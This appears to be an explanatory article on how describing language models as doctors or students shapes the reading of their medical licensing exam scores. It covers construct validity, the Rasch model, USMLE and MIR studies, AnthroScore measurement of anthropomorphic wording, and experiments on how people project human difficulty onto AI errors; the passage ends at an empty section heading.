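# How describing language models as doctors or students affects the reading of their exam results

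## What an exam pass shows about a person, and why a language model differs

People often report a language model's performance on questions written for doctors by saying that it "passed the medical licensing exam." The exam is usually the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors take in three parts, called Steps, before they can practice independently. A hospital considering using the model has to decide what to conclude from the claim.

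If the claim were about a job applicant, the hospital could conclude that the applicant has almost certainly been through medical school, examined patients under supervision, and learned enough medicine to satisfy a licensing board. When the claim is about a model, the hospital can safely conclude only that the model picked the right option for some share of a set of questions. Further evidence might justify concluding more, perhaps much more.

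Saying that a model "passed" an exam is anthropomorphic framing, which means describing a model in words that present it as a person, such as "doctor", "student" or "understands". This framing can make readers overestimate or underestimate the model. A reader who pictures a doctor may credit the model with bedside skills that nobody tested. The same reader may dismiss the model after hearing that it failed at something a child can do, because a doctor who failed at it would be unfit to work.

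### How researchers give an exam to a model

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as trained this way and then trained further on human feedback. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average with and without the further training. The model's "answer" is the text it produces to continue the question.

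Testing a language model looks little like sitting an exam in a hall. Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, gave several models the test that Spanish doctors sit to compete for residency places. A script took each text question from a spreadsheet, sent it to the model with its four options, and stored the option number the model returned. The researchers entered the 24 questions with images by hand, each in a new conversation so that nothing carried over from one question to the next. They compared the stored answers with the official answer key.

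A model can also give different answers when asked the same question again. Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, asked ChatGPT 377 official sample questions three times each. It answered 76 of them, about a fifth, correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

### What links a score to competence

Test developers call a single exam question an item, and the share of test-takers who answer it correctly is its item facility. The quality a test is meant to measure, such as clinical competence, is the construct. Nobody can observe clinical competence directly, so test developers have to infer it from scores. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports that inference, and it depends on who took the test as well as what the test contains. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing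 AI?* gives the example of a candidate who saw the exam paper the night before. The candidate's score may be excellent, but nobody can infer anything from it.

The simplest mathematical model of a test is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, ability, and each item one number, difficulty, on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

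When a candidate's ability equals an item's difficulty, her chance of answering correctly is one half. If she answers 73% of the items of difficulty 0 correctly, her ability must be about 1, since 1/(1 + e^−1) is 0.73. That number is enough to forecast her results on items she has never seen. Her chance is 95% on an easy item of difficulty −2, where the gap between ability and difficulty is 3, and 27% on a hard item of difficulty 2, where the gap is −1.

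An exam score can forecast how a person will answer other questions because people mostly agree on which questions are hard. Test developers estimate difficulty from people's answers, and if most candidates get an item wrong, the next candidate probably will too. The forecast can fail for a language model because it requires measurement invariance, which here means that the model finds the same items hard as people do. Yaneva's team compared ChatGPT's right and wrong answers with the share of real candidates who had answered each item correctly. The average correlation was 0.22 for Step 1, 0.23 for Step 2 and 0.03 for Step 3. Even a human candidate's correlation would fall well short of 1, because right-or-wrong answers to single items are noisy, but the Step 3 figure indicates almost no agreement between ChatGPT and the candidates on which items were hard.

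A model's failure is as hard to interpret as its success. A person who misses an easy item (difficulty −2) probably has low ability and will miss most of the harder ones. A model that misses it may still get the harder ones right, in which case an evaluator who stops testing there will rate it too low.

### Why a pass is informative about a person

A pass is informative about a person partly because the exam's makers designed and checked the exam on people. They build every version of a USMLE Step to the same content and difficulty specifications, then adjust the scores statistically so that a given result means the same on each version. The familiar pass mark of "about 60%" only approximates the standard this process produces.

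*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) compared the exam scores of 1,744 physicians with deaths among the 150,907 hospital patients they treated in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjustment for characteristics of patients, physicians and hospitals. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results in two postgraduate exams to later disciplinary sanctions.

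These links are modest. The American study came from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-sponsors the exam, and differences between physicians accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a systematic review that found minimal correlation between scores on the first two Steps and other ratings of trainees, such as supervisors' ratings. Even for a human applicant, the score alone would give a hospital fairly little to rely on.

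A US medical licence requires more than passing exam scores. The candidate must also complete a medical degree and a residency, in which senior doctors watch them work. Candidates usually study for two years before Step 1 of the US licensing exam, spend another year and a half to two years in clinical rotations before the clinical knowledge part of Step 2, and complete at least six months of postgraduate training before Step 3 (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*). *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* (Thirunavukarasu, 2023) argues on these grounds that a high exam score can indicate clinical potential but cannot show that a model, or a person, practises safely. The pass mark is a minimum for people who have met all the other requirements, and there is no particular reason why it should be the right minimum for a program that has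 met none of them.

Exam writers can also leave a great deal out, because people who know the facts can usually apply them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat the example of a biology exam, which won't ask whether each animal is born, lives for a while and dies. Every student knows this, but anyone running a barnyard needs to understand it. In medicine, one of the skills that goes untested is gathering information. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) points out that exam questions assume the facts supplied are enough to choose an answer, while a real patient's records may leave the decision open. A newly licensed doctor has met that situation on the wards, but a model's ability to handle it has to be tested.

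### How exam scores became headline evidence

The medical claim began to spread with a small study of ChatGPT by Kung and colleagues. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* listed ChatGPT as its third author in the December 2022 preprint, but not in the journal version of February 2023. The team took 376 sample questions from the exam's public website, removed those with images, and reported performance "at or near the passing threshold" on all three Steps. By the time the journal version appeared, MedPage Today had reported that AI passes the exam, and Medscape had written that the bot did so without cramming, unlike students.

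The scores were lower than the headlines suggest. ChatGPT often gave no definite answer, so the percentages depend on how those cases are counted. The table below compares the Kung figures with those from the later replication by Yaneva's team, for text-only questions in their original multiple-choice form.

| Exam | Kung and colleagues, indefinite answers left out | Kung and colleagues, indefinite answers counted wrong | Yaneva and colleagues, range over three runs |
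|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 55.8% | 36.1% | 66.7–69.9% |
| Step 2 (clinical knowledge) | 59.1% | 56.9% | 67.6–72.2% |
| Step 3 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 59.7–65.3% |

The real exam counts a missing answer as wrong, and by that rule ChatGPT passed no part of it in the original study. In the replication, however, Yaneva and her colleagues, all employees of the National Board of Medical Examiners, judged the results consistent with passing Step 1 and the clinical knowledge part of Step 2. They did not extend this to Step 3, because the sample questions were easier than the real ones and the real exam includes a computer simulation that ChatGPT had not been given. They also noted that ChatGPT scored well below the typical candidate, and that no AI system had ever taken an actual USMLE paper, since the papers are secret. The headlines therefore overstated the results, though ChatGPT was not far from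 the pass mark.

Scores also depended on the choice of questions. In another early study, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, ChatGPT scored 64.4% on official sample questions for Step 1 and 44% on a commercial question bank for the same Step. On 10 February 2023, the day after the Kung paper appeared in its journal, the exam's organisers objected that the practice questions did not represent the whole exam, which also uses pictures, heart sounds and simulations (USMLE, 2023). They called the evidence that AI could pass "insufficient", but added that they would not be surprised to see dramatic improvement.

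The following month OpenAI released GPT-4 with a table of more than thirty exam and contest results, most of them listed with the equivalent percentile among human test-takers. In one sentence, the company described the model as less capable than people in many real-world scenarios but said it showed "human-level performance" on professional and academic benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. The bar exam result, around the top 10% of test-takers, drew the most attention.

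Other rows of the table show a mix of results that would be odd in a student. On Advanced Placement exams, which are taken in American schools, GPT-4 earned the top grade in biology but scored in the bottom quarter in English literature. It reached the top percentile in a biology olympiad and the bottom 5% in competitive programming. It also scored 77% on the Advanced Sommelier exam, which OpenAI labelled "theory knowledge", a suitable label because GPT-4 cannot taste wine.

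Within weeks, AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, raised two objections. The first was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the second more serious: models solve problems differently from people, so a score that predicts a person's work may not predict a model's. They credited the linguist Emily Bender with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. They used the bar exam as an example because it relies heavily on knowledge of legal subject matter, which is what language models are best at. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a researcher named Martinez later said that GPT-4 had struggled most with the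 essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's daily work.

*Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) collected similar doubts from psychologists and AI researchers, including Taylor Webb. Webb had found that GPT-3, an earlier model, beat undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy. But when asked how to move gumballs between two bowls with a posterboard and a cardboard tube, GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate contraptions that could not work. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, said of human tests given to machines, "It doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human."

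Some of this evidence is out of date, because newer models often don't repeat the particular failures of older ones. Mitchell showed that a reworded business-school question could fool ChatGPT, but a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's post reported that GPT-4 got the reworded question right every time. The construct validity objection doesn't depend on any particular failure, and it applies as much to a model that scores 99% as to one that scores 60%.

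### Scores near the ceiling

Leading models now score close to 99% on MedQA, the usual benchmark. It is a public set of USMLE-style questions, most of which its compilers gathered from test-preparation websites. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), the best score rose from 60.2% in 2022 to 94.7%, and even a small model with nine billion parameters now beats GPT-4's 86.1%. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores between 92% and 99% for four recent models. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because almost all of them score above 95% (*MedQA*, 2026).

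Fresh questions produce the same picture. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues ran their models two days after the Spanish authorities released the 2026 paper, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 199 of 200 questions right. Expert teachers from an exam-preparation academy got 194, and the average candidate, among those who volunteered their answer sheets, got 131. (The education company Healthcademia funded the study, which also tested its chatbot; that scored 171.)

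There is therefore little doubt that a model can reach the pass mark, but it is still unclear what a near-perfect score means. Researchers who report similar scores draw different conclusions. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 studies and found that 13 of 16 models scored above a 60% pass mark, which they took as support for using models in medical education and decision support. They called licensing exams "reliable benchmarks" for models, partly because the exams have strong content validity, which test developers had established for human candidates. Carpio Salmerón and colleagues reported higher scores but warned against reading them as evidence of clinical competence. High scores on one kind of test also don't guarantee progress on another. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about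 medical research abstracts, *From Small to Large* reports a best score of 81.6% in 2026, compared with 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Describing, instructing and selling a model as a doctor

Three practices often go by the same name in discussions of "AI doctors", and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Researchers and journalists may describe a model as a doctor. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of four models on past Spanish exams, does so in its title. *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026) does so through its scoring, which marks each model as a pass or a fail under the official Korean rule for human candidates (at least 40% in each session and 60% overall). These descriptions come after the model has answered, so they can affect only the people who read them.

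A tester may also add a sentence to the prompt, the text that the model receives, telling it to act as a doctor. This can change the answers. Carpio Salmerón's team asked each question once without such an instruction and once after telling the model that it was a specialist with experience of preparing candidates for the exam. With the instruction, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 98% to 99%, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting fell from 199 correct answers out of 200 to 197, and several versions of Anthropic's Claude scored the same or worse. Differences of two questions could easily be chance, and the team ran no significance tests, so the safest reading is that the instruction made little consistent difference on this exam.

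A company may present a product to patients as a doctor, for example by giving it a doctor's name and a profile picture in a white coat. Whether patients then trust it too much is a question about the product and its users. It is separate from how researchers describe language models, because companies and researchers can each call a model a doctor without the other doing so.

### Three claims to test separately

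The complaint about describing models as doctors or students contains three claims, and they could turn out differently.

The first claim is that people commonly describe language models as doctors or students. Researchers can settle this by counting examples, given a workable rule for what counts as describing a model in human terms. A high count would not show that these descriptions do harm, since a common way of speaking may not mislead anyone.

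The second claim is that the framing influences which tests researchers choose. Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told Heaven that the trust in human tests as measures of models "stems from a tendency to anthropomorphize". She may be right, but researchers also have practical reasons for picking an exam. Thirunavukarasu suggests that exam results are popular because they are easy to produce and understand. Kasagga and colleagues value the exams' uniform, board-approved questions, which let them compare models across countries and languages. An exam also comes with an answer key and often with human scores to compare with the model's. To support the claim, someone would have to show that researchers who think of models as people choose different tests from researchers who don't.

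The third claim, and the one that matters most to the hospital, is that the framing changes how people read results. Suppose one manager reads that a model "passed the licensing exam" and another reads that it answered 95% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. If the wording has no effect, the two should on average be equally willing to use the model on a ward and equally quick to withdraw it after a mistake that no doctor would make.

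## Finding and measuring human-like descriptions in research papers

Measurements of how often researchers describe language models as people depend heavily on the rule for which sentences count. Two published figures for computational linguistics papers from 2022 are 11% and 40%. A reviewer can apply such a rule by hand to a single exam study, but a survey of thousands of papers needs a program.

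### Marking up a paper by hand

A reviewer can begin with the title, abstract and conclusions, which have the most readers, and copy out every sentence that mentions the model. The reviewer can then check these sentences for four kinds of wording.

Role nouns, such as "doctor", "student" or "trainee", describe a model as if it held a human position. *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026), which tested two models on 200 practice questions, states in its introduction that on most specialist exams GPT-4o "has performed at the level of a human medical trainee". A title can also present models as exam candidates without a role noun, as in *When AI models take the exam*, which compared five models with students on four university course exams in Spain.

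Mental verbs include "understands", "knows" and "reasons". They often appear as nouns in formal prose, so a search for the verbs alone would miss some descriptions. *Evaluation of large language models in medical examinations*, the plan for a review of exam studies, describes models as having "cognitive reasoning and language comprehension approaching human levels".

Exam verbs include "passed", "failed" and "sat". The introduction to *Performance of multimodal large language models on image‐based surgical anatomy, anatomical pathology* cites a review of 45 studies in which GPT-4 "passed nearly 90%" of the licensing exams and "outperformed medical students" in 76.5% of comparisons.

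Rankings place the model at a stage of a human career, such as "the level of third- and fourth-year medical students", another phrase from the medical ethics study. Some rankings are easier to check than others. *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing* puts GPT-4 between the 92nd and 99th percentile of human test-takers on the German licensing exam, and a reader can look up who those test-takers were. *A 2-Tiered Rescue Protocol to Mitigate Difficulty-Based Failures* calls a GPT-4 score of 94% on the same exam "expert-level", which is harder to interpret because people who sit a licensing exam are not experts yet.

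A word list won't settle every case. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied news writing about AI and found that even "learns", read in context, did not always treat the technology like a person, as News From The States reported. A marker therefore needs some rules for borderline cases, and these are reasonable ones:

- Leave two scores side by side unmarked. "GPT-4o answered 70% correctly and the average test-taker 71%" compares results without giving the model a human rank.
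- Leave out words addressed to the model, such as the "Are you sure?" that the researchers behind *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* asked after every answer.
- Note comparisons with objects separately. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, used Japan's national medical exam and compared the models with a book.
- Mark unflattering words as well. "Struggles" and "confused" present the model as a person just as "understands" does, and they may lead a reader to underrate it.

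Critics of language models' exam scores often compare the models to students, just as enthusiasts do. Suhana Bedi, a doctoral student at Stanford, and her colleagues altered the answer options in a set of exam questions, and the accuracy of all six models they tested fell. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) reports that she compared the models to "a student who aces practice tests" but fails when the wording changes. Most readers would conclude that such a student had memorised the answers without learning the subject. That may be true of the models too, but the comparison is not evidence for it.

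The result is best reported as the share of sentences mentioning the model that contain at least one mark. A phrase like "the level of a human medical trainee" contains both a role noun and a ranking, but its sentence should count only once. Having a second person mark the same sentences independently also helps, because people disagree about this more than they expect. When two researchers marked 300 sentences for the study that introduced AnthroScore, described below, their first-round agreement was only 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They discussed their disagreements, marked the sentences again and reached 0.87.

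### How AnthroScore works

The best-known automatic measure of human-like description is *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024), which relies on English pronouns. Writers use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, so the pronoun that best fits a sentence indicates whether the sentence presents its subject as a person or a thing.

1. It finds each sentence that mentions the system and replaces the system's name with a blank.
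2. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives a probability for each word that could go in the blank.
3. The program divides the total probability of the human pronouns by that of the non-human ones and takes the natural logarithm.

In its simplest form:

score = ln( P(he or she) / P(it) )

The original version also counts "him", "her" and "its". A score of 0 means a human pronoun and "it" fit equally well. A score of 1 means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely, and −1 means the reverse. A text's score is the average over its sentences.

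Suppose an abstract mentions ChatGPT in three sentences. The probabilities here are invented.

| Sentence with the name removed | P(he or she) | P(it) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ____ passed the licensing exam. | 0.48 | 0.06 | 8 | 2.08 |
| ____ returned an option number for every question. | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| ____ runs on a single graphics card. | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

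The average is −0.77, so on the whole the abstract presents ChatGPT as a thing.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, changed this into a yes-or-no measure that counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above 0. The invented abstract would count because of its first sentence. The resulting percentages are easy to understand, but they don't account for how often an abstract mentions a model. If each mention had an independent one-in-ten chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with two mentions would have a 19% chance of counting, and one with five would have a 41% chance. Some of any increase over time could therefore come from abstracts mentioning models more often.

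Two of the original score's creators checked it by judging 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above their sample's average, which was −3.28 in a random sample and 1.32 in a sample chosen to include more extreme sentences. This is good evidence that higher scores go with more human-like wording, but the check did not test the cut-off at 0 that the yes-or-no version uses.

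The score depends on which pronoun fits a sentence, not on what the sentence claims about the system, so single sentences can get surprising scores. One of the high-scoring examples that Cheng and colleagues list begins "Large language models don't actually think", and one of the low-scoring examples is about AI models that can mimic human cognition.

Verbs typical of sentences that score high on AnthroScore include "pass" and "understand", as one would hope, but also "achieve", "train" and "prompt", which are ordinary words in technical writing about models. "Outperform" is typical of low-scoring sentences, probably because computer scientists often write that one program outperforms another. AnthroScore may therefore miss "GPT-4 outperformed medical students", one of the most common claims in papers on exam results. Anyone using it on such papers should first compare its scores with a hand-marked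 sample and check that its list of system names includes the models in question. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) added its own keywords when applying the score to public discussion of language models in health.

A newer option is to instruct a large language model to find anthropomorphic wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) checked this method against human markers on 100 short texts. The humans had also found 94% of the instances the model flagged, and the model caught 92% of the instances the humans found. The texts were survey participants' descriptions of a chatbot conversation, which are simpler than medical abstracts, so a reviewer of papers on exam results would need to repeat the check.

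### How common the wording is

Cheng and colleagues applied the original score to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to about 55,000 in computational linguistics. Average scores rose over the period in both collections. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers, and news headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts.

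The result for headlines can be consistent with that of Mackiewicz and Aune, who were surprised to find that news articles did not typically describe AI in human terms. The random sample averaged −3.28, which means that "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she" in a typical sentence. Headlines can score well above that and still mostly treat AI as a thing.

Ibrahim and Cheng used their yes-or-no version to extend the count to the end of 2024. The only hand count to compare with theirs is in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, which examined the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Ninety concerned language models, and 36 of those used anthropomorphic terms.

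| Source | Abstracts | Period | Share with human-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Cheng, computer science | 158,847 | January 2023 to December 2024 | 34%, rising to 40% |
| Ibrahim and Cheng, language-model papers within that set | not stated | same | over 40%, rising to 48% |
| Ibrahim and Cheng, computational linguistics | 41,836 | 2007 to 2022 | 5%, rising to 11% |
| *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, hand count | 90 | 2022 | 40% |

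The computer science percentages in the paper's text don't match the accompanying chart, whose vertical axis runs only from 12% to 30%. All of them fall outside that range. The caption refers to abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, while the text counts abstracts with at least one. This could explain the mismatch, but the same caption covers the chart for computational linguistics, which agrees with the text. The caption also gives an end date of October 2024, while the text gives December 2024. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), doesn't resolve the mismatch, since it has the same percentages but gives the number of abstracts as over 200,000.

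The lower figures may be closer to the truth. Cheng and colleagues found that language research had the highest average score among the ten largest categories of computer science and statistics, so it would be strange if only 11% of computational linguistics abstracts counted in 2022 but 34% of all computer science abstracts counted the following January. Levels nearer the bottom of the chart's axis would fit that finding better. The text and chart agree on the direction of the trend, so until someone reruns the analysis, the direction is safer to cite than the percentages.

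The gap between 11% and 40% for 2022 probably has more to do with the rules for what counts as anthropomorphic. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* includes even "the model solves the problem of...", on the grounds that a model is a set of weights that a researcher uses to find a solution. By that standard, many ordinary sentences about software would count. The hand count also covered only one conference, while the automatic count covered the whole ACL archive.

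None of these counts covers medical journals. Human-like wording is clearly common in computer science, and examples from exam studies are easy to find, but its frequency in exam studies could be higher or lower than any figure in the table.

### From "dataset" to "general intelligence"

Researchers can also describe the test itself in human terms. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) trace how descriptions of benchmarks have changed. The creators of MNIST (1998), which contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet (2009), which contains labelled photographs, presented them as "datasets" or "databases" for checking how accurately a program classified images. In 2020 the creators of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, said it was meant to "measure knowledge acquired during pretraining". By 2024 the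 creators of MMLU-Pro, an updated version, were describing MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence".

None of the three original teams had made that claim. Similarly, BIG-Bench did not claim that its collection of language tasks measured any underlying ability, but a later spin-off, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, described its predecessors as tests of "general reasoning capabilities". Later papers can thus make grander claims for a benchmark without any new evidence about what it measures.

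Sühr and colleagues support their account with a few well-known benchmarks rather than a count across a large sample, so they show that the shift happened in some prominent cases but not how often it happened. The shift still matters when judging a score, because an author who calls a benchmark a measure of general intelligence, rather than just describing its contents as a dataset, is claiming that it measures a construct and needs to give evidence of construct validity. When marking up a paper, it therefore helps to record what the authors say their test measures and compare this with what the test's creators said.

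### Why authors write this way

A high count of human-like phrases is weak evidence of what researchers believe about a model. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is often to assume it "wants" to protect its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can talk this way for practical reasons without taking any view about what the program really is. A researcher who writes that GPT-4 "understands" a question may be doing the same. The medical ethics study compared models with trainees, but it also warned that its questions "are not validated measures of ethical reasoning" and that nobody outside the question banks knew how the human averages were calculated. Someone who counted the human-like phrases but skipped the methods section would misjudge how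 much the study claimed.

The counts also can't establish that thinking of models as human-like led researchers to choose human exams. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that the wording reflects deeper assumptions, including that researchers should measure models the way they measure people. That is plausible, but the choice of exam could also influence the wording. Once a team has given a model a licensing exam, "passed" and "candidate" are the obvious words for the result. Researchers who use human exams don't always describe models as people, either. Liu and colleagues used a human exam but compared the models with a textbook.

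Ibrahim and Cheng do not want researchers to give up human-like language. They credit comparisons with people for some advances, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user tells a model to work through a problem step by step. They also say that familiar terms help researchers explain their work to people outside the field, and that some human framing may be unavoidable, even desirable, for systems trained on human writing and built to talk with people. Cheng and colleagues describe a double bind in which human-like language encourages misconceptions about models, but instructions phrased as if to a person, such as "Think step-by-step", often get better results.

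Freire and colleagues also accept mental terms as shorthand, provided the author makes clear how far the comparison with people goes. For exam results, they prefer to say that ChatGPT's outputs scored similarly to people's on that benchmark, rather than that "ChatGPT performs at a human level".

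## Whether the description changes how people read a model's results

Replacing "the model passed" with "the model's outputs scored similarly to people's" is useful only if readers draw different conclusions from the two sentences. Most of the relevant experiments study how people form expectations about AI in general, and only a few vary how the model is described. It helps to consider the two kinds of experiment separately, because people may judge a model by human standards whatever description they read.

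### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

In *Human Learning about AI*, the economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) introduced the term "human projection" for the expectation that the same tasks will be hard or easy for a model as for people. Someone who projects reads a model's answers the way an examiner reads a student's. The Rasch formula, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, can show how projection affects their beliefs.

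Suppose a reader thinks a model's ability is either 2 or 0 and considers both equally likely. The reader then sees it fail an easy item, of difficulty −2. A model of ability 2 would fail this item 1.8% of the time and a model of ability 0 would fail it 11.9% of the time. The equal starting chances cancel out, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the model has high ability is now

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.119) = 0.13

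Failing a hard item, of difficulty 2, is much weaker evidence of low ability. The high-ability model would fail it half the time and the low-ability model 88% of the time, which leaves a 36% chance of high ability. Passing the hard item raises the chance to 81%. Passing the easy one raises it only to 53%, because either model would probably have passed.

This reasoning is sound if the model makes more errors on questions that people find harder. Suppose instead that a strong model answers 90% of questions correctly and a weak one 60%, however hard people find them. A failure on any question should then cut the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 20%, and a pass on any question should raise it to 60%.

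| What the reader sees | Chance of a strong model, if human difficulty predicts its errors | Chance of a strong model, if human difficulty is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy item | 13% | 20% |
| Fails the hard item | 36% | 20% |
| Passes the easy item | 53% | 60% |
| Passes the hard item | 81% | 60% |

In the second situation, a reader who projects judges the model too harshly for failing an easy question, too leniently for failing a hard one and too favorably for answering a hard one correctly. Most readers could not answer the questions on a licensing exam, so a headline about a model passing one is likely to impress them too much.

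To test whether people reason like this, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, a test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's human difficulty by the share of adults online who got it wrong. ChatGPT (the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5) answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults, and its errors were almost unrelated to human difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to solve ten of the problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Another 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Both groups earned small bonuses for accuracy.

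Participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while their estimates for a person fell from about 85% to 30%. They therefore expected ChatGPT to do better than a person at every level of difficulty, but still to struggle where people struggle. The smaller drop for ChatGPT may mostly reflect a higher opinion of its ability, rather than a belief that what is hard for people is only partly a guide to what is hard for ChatGPT. The tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people gave estimates for people that fell at almost the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT.

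The estimates about ChatGPT were almost useless as forecasts, explaining only 0.2% of the variation in its results. The estimates about people explained 39% of the variation in theirs, but this comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The human result for each problem was an average over dozens of people, while ChatGPT's was a single right or wrong answer, which is harder to predict.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a mistake in itself. Someone who knows little about a model has to start somewhere, and how people would do is a natural starting point. They express the degree of projection as a number λ between 0 and 1:

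perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the model)

At λ = 0 the reader judges the model only by what is hard for the model, and at λ = 1 only by what is hard for people. A high λ does little harm if mostly the same things are hard for both, so the harm from projection has to be assessed separately for each model and test.

### Mistakes that no person would make

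Projection can also make people underrate a model. In another part of the maths study, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their estimate. As the theory predicts, a success raised estimates more when that other problem was hard, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. The regression results imply a gap between hard and easy problems of about 13 percentage points for successes but only about 5 for failures. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people overrate a model after a hard success than that they underrate it after an easy failure.

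Failures did have more influence in a larger survey. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from one answer to another, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would and focused on those.

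They then used the program to predict people's reactions to 10,000 new pairs. On average, it predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would probably leave a person's view of the model's chemistry knowledge unchanged, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change it. The worked example above has the same pattern. Passing the easy item raised the reader's estimate from 50% to 53%, and failing it lowered the estimate to 13%.

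Dreyfuss and Raux also went outside the laboratory to test how people react to strange mistakes, using a chatbot called Dewey on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to one on a stored list and returns an answer that the site's staff have checked, so its typical error is a good answer to the wrong question. When one parent asked which car seat was best, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. When another asked nearly the same question, it discussed brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person might plausibly have made the first mistake.

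The researchers found five such pairs in real conversations. One group of parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, and another had rated one as a much less reasonable misunderstanding than the other. The researchers then showed each of 905 current or prospective parents three conversations in which Dewey did well, followed by two in which it made an error. 451 parents saw the more reasonable errors, and the other 454 saw the less reasonable ones.

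Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups, but the fall was 80% larger after the unreasonable errors, and the fall in trust was 75% larger. At the end, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) had used Dewey, so the result for use is much less certain than the result for the choice of link.

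Everyone saw the same presentation of Dewey, so the study is evidence of projection but can't show the effect of a description. It also doesn't settle whether the parents were wrong to react as they did. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, which suggests that the parents overreacted to Dewey. But the study covered only one chatbot, and strange mistakes could be a fair warning sign when someone is choosing among several.

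A hospital that overreacts to a strange mistake may also have trouble finding out that it overreacted. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that, under full projection, a refusal to use an AI system can always persist, because people who never use the system see no results that could change their minds. Overconfidence is easier to correct because overconfident users keep seeing the system's errors.

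### How far one result spreads

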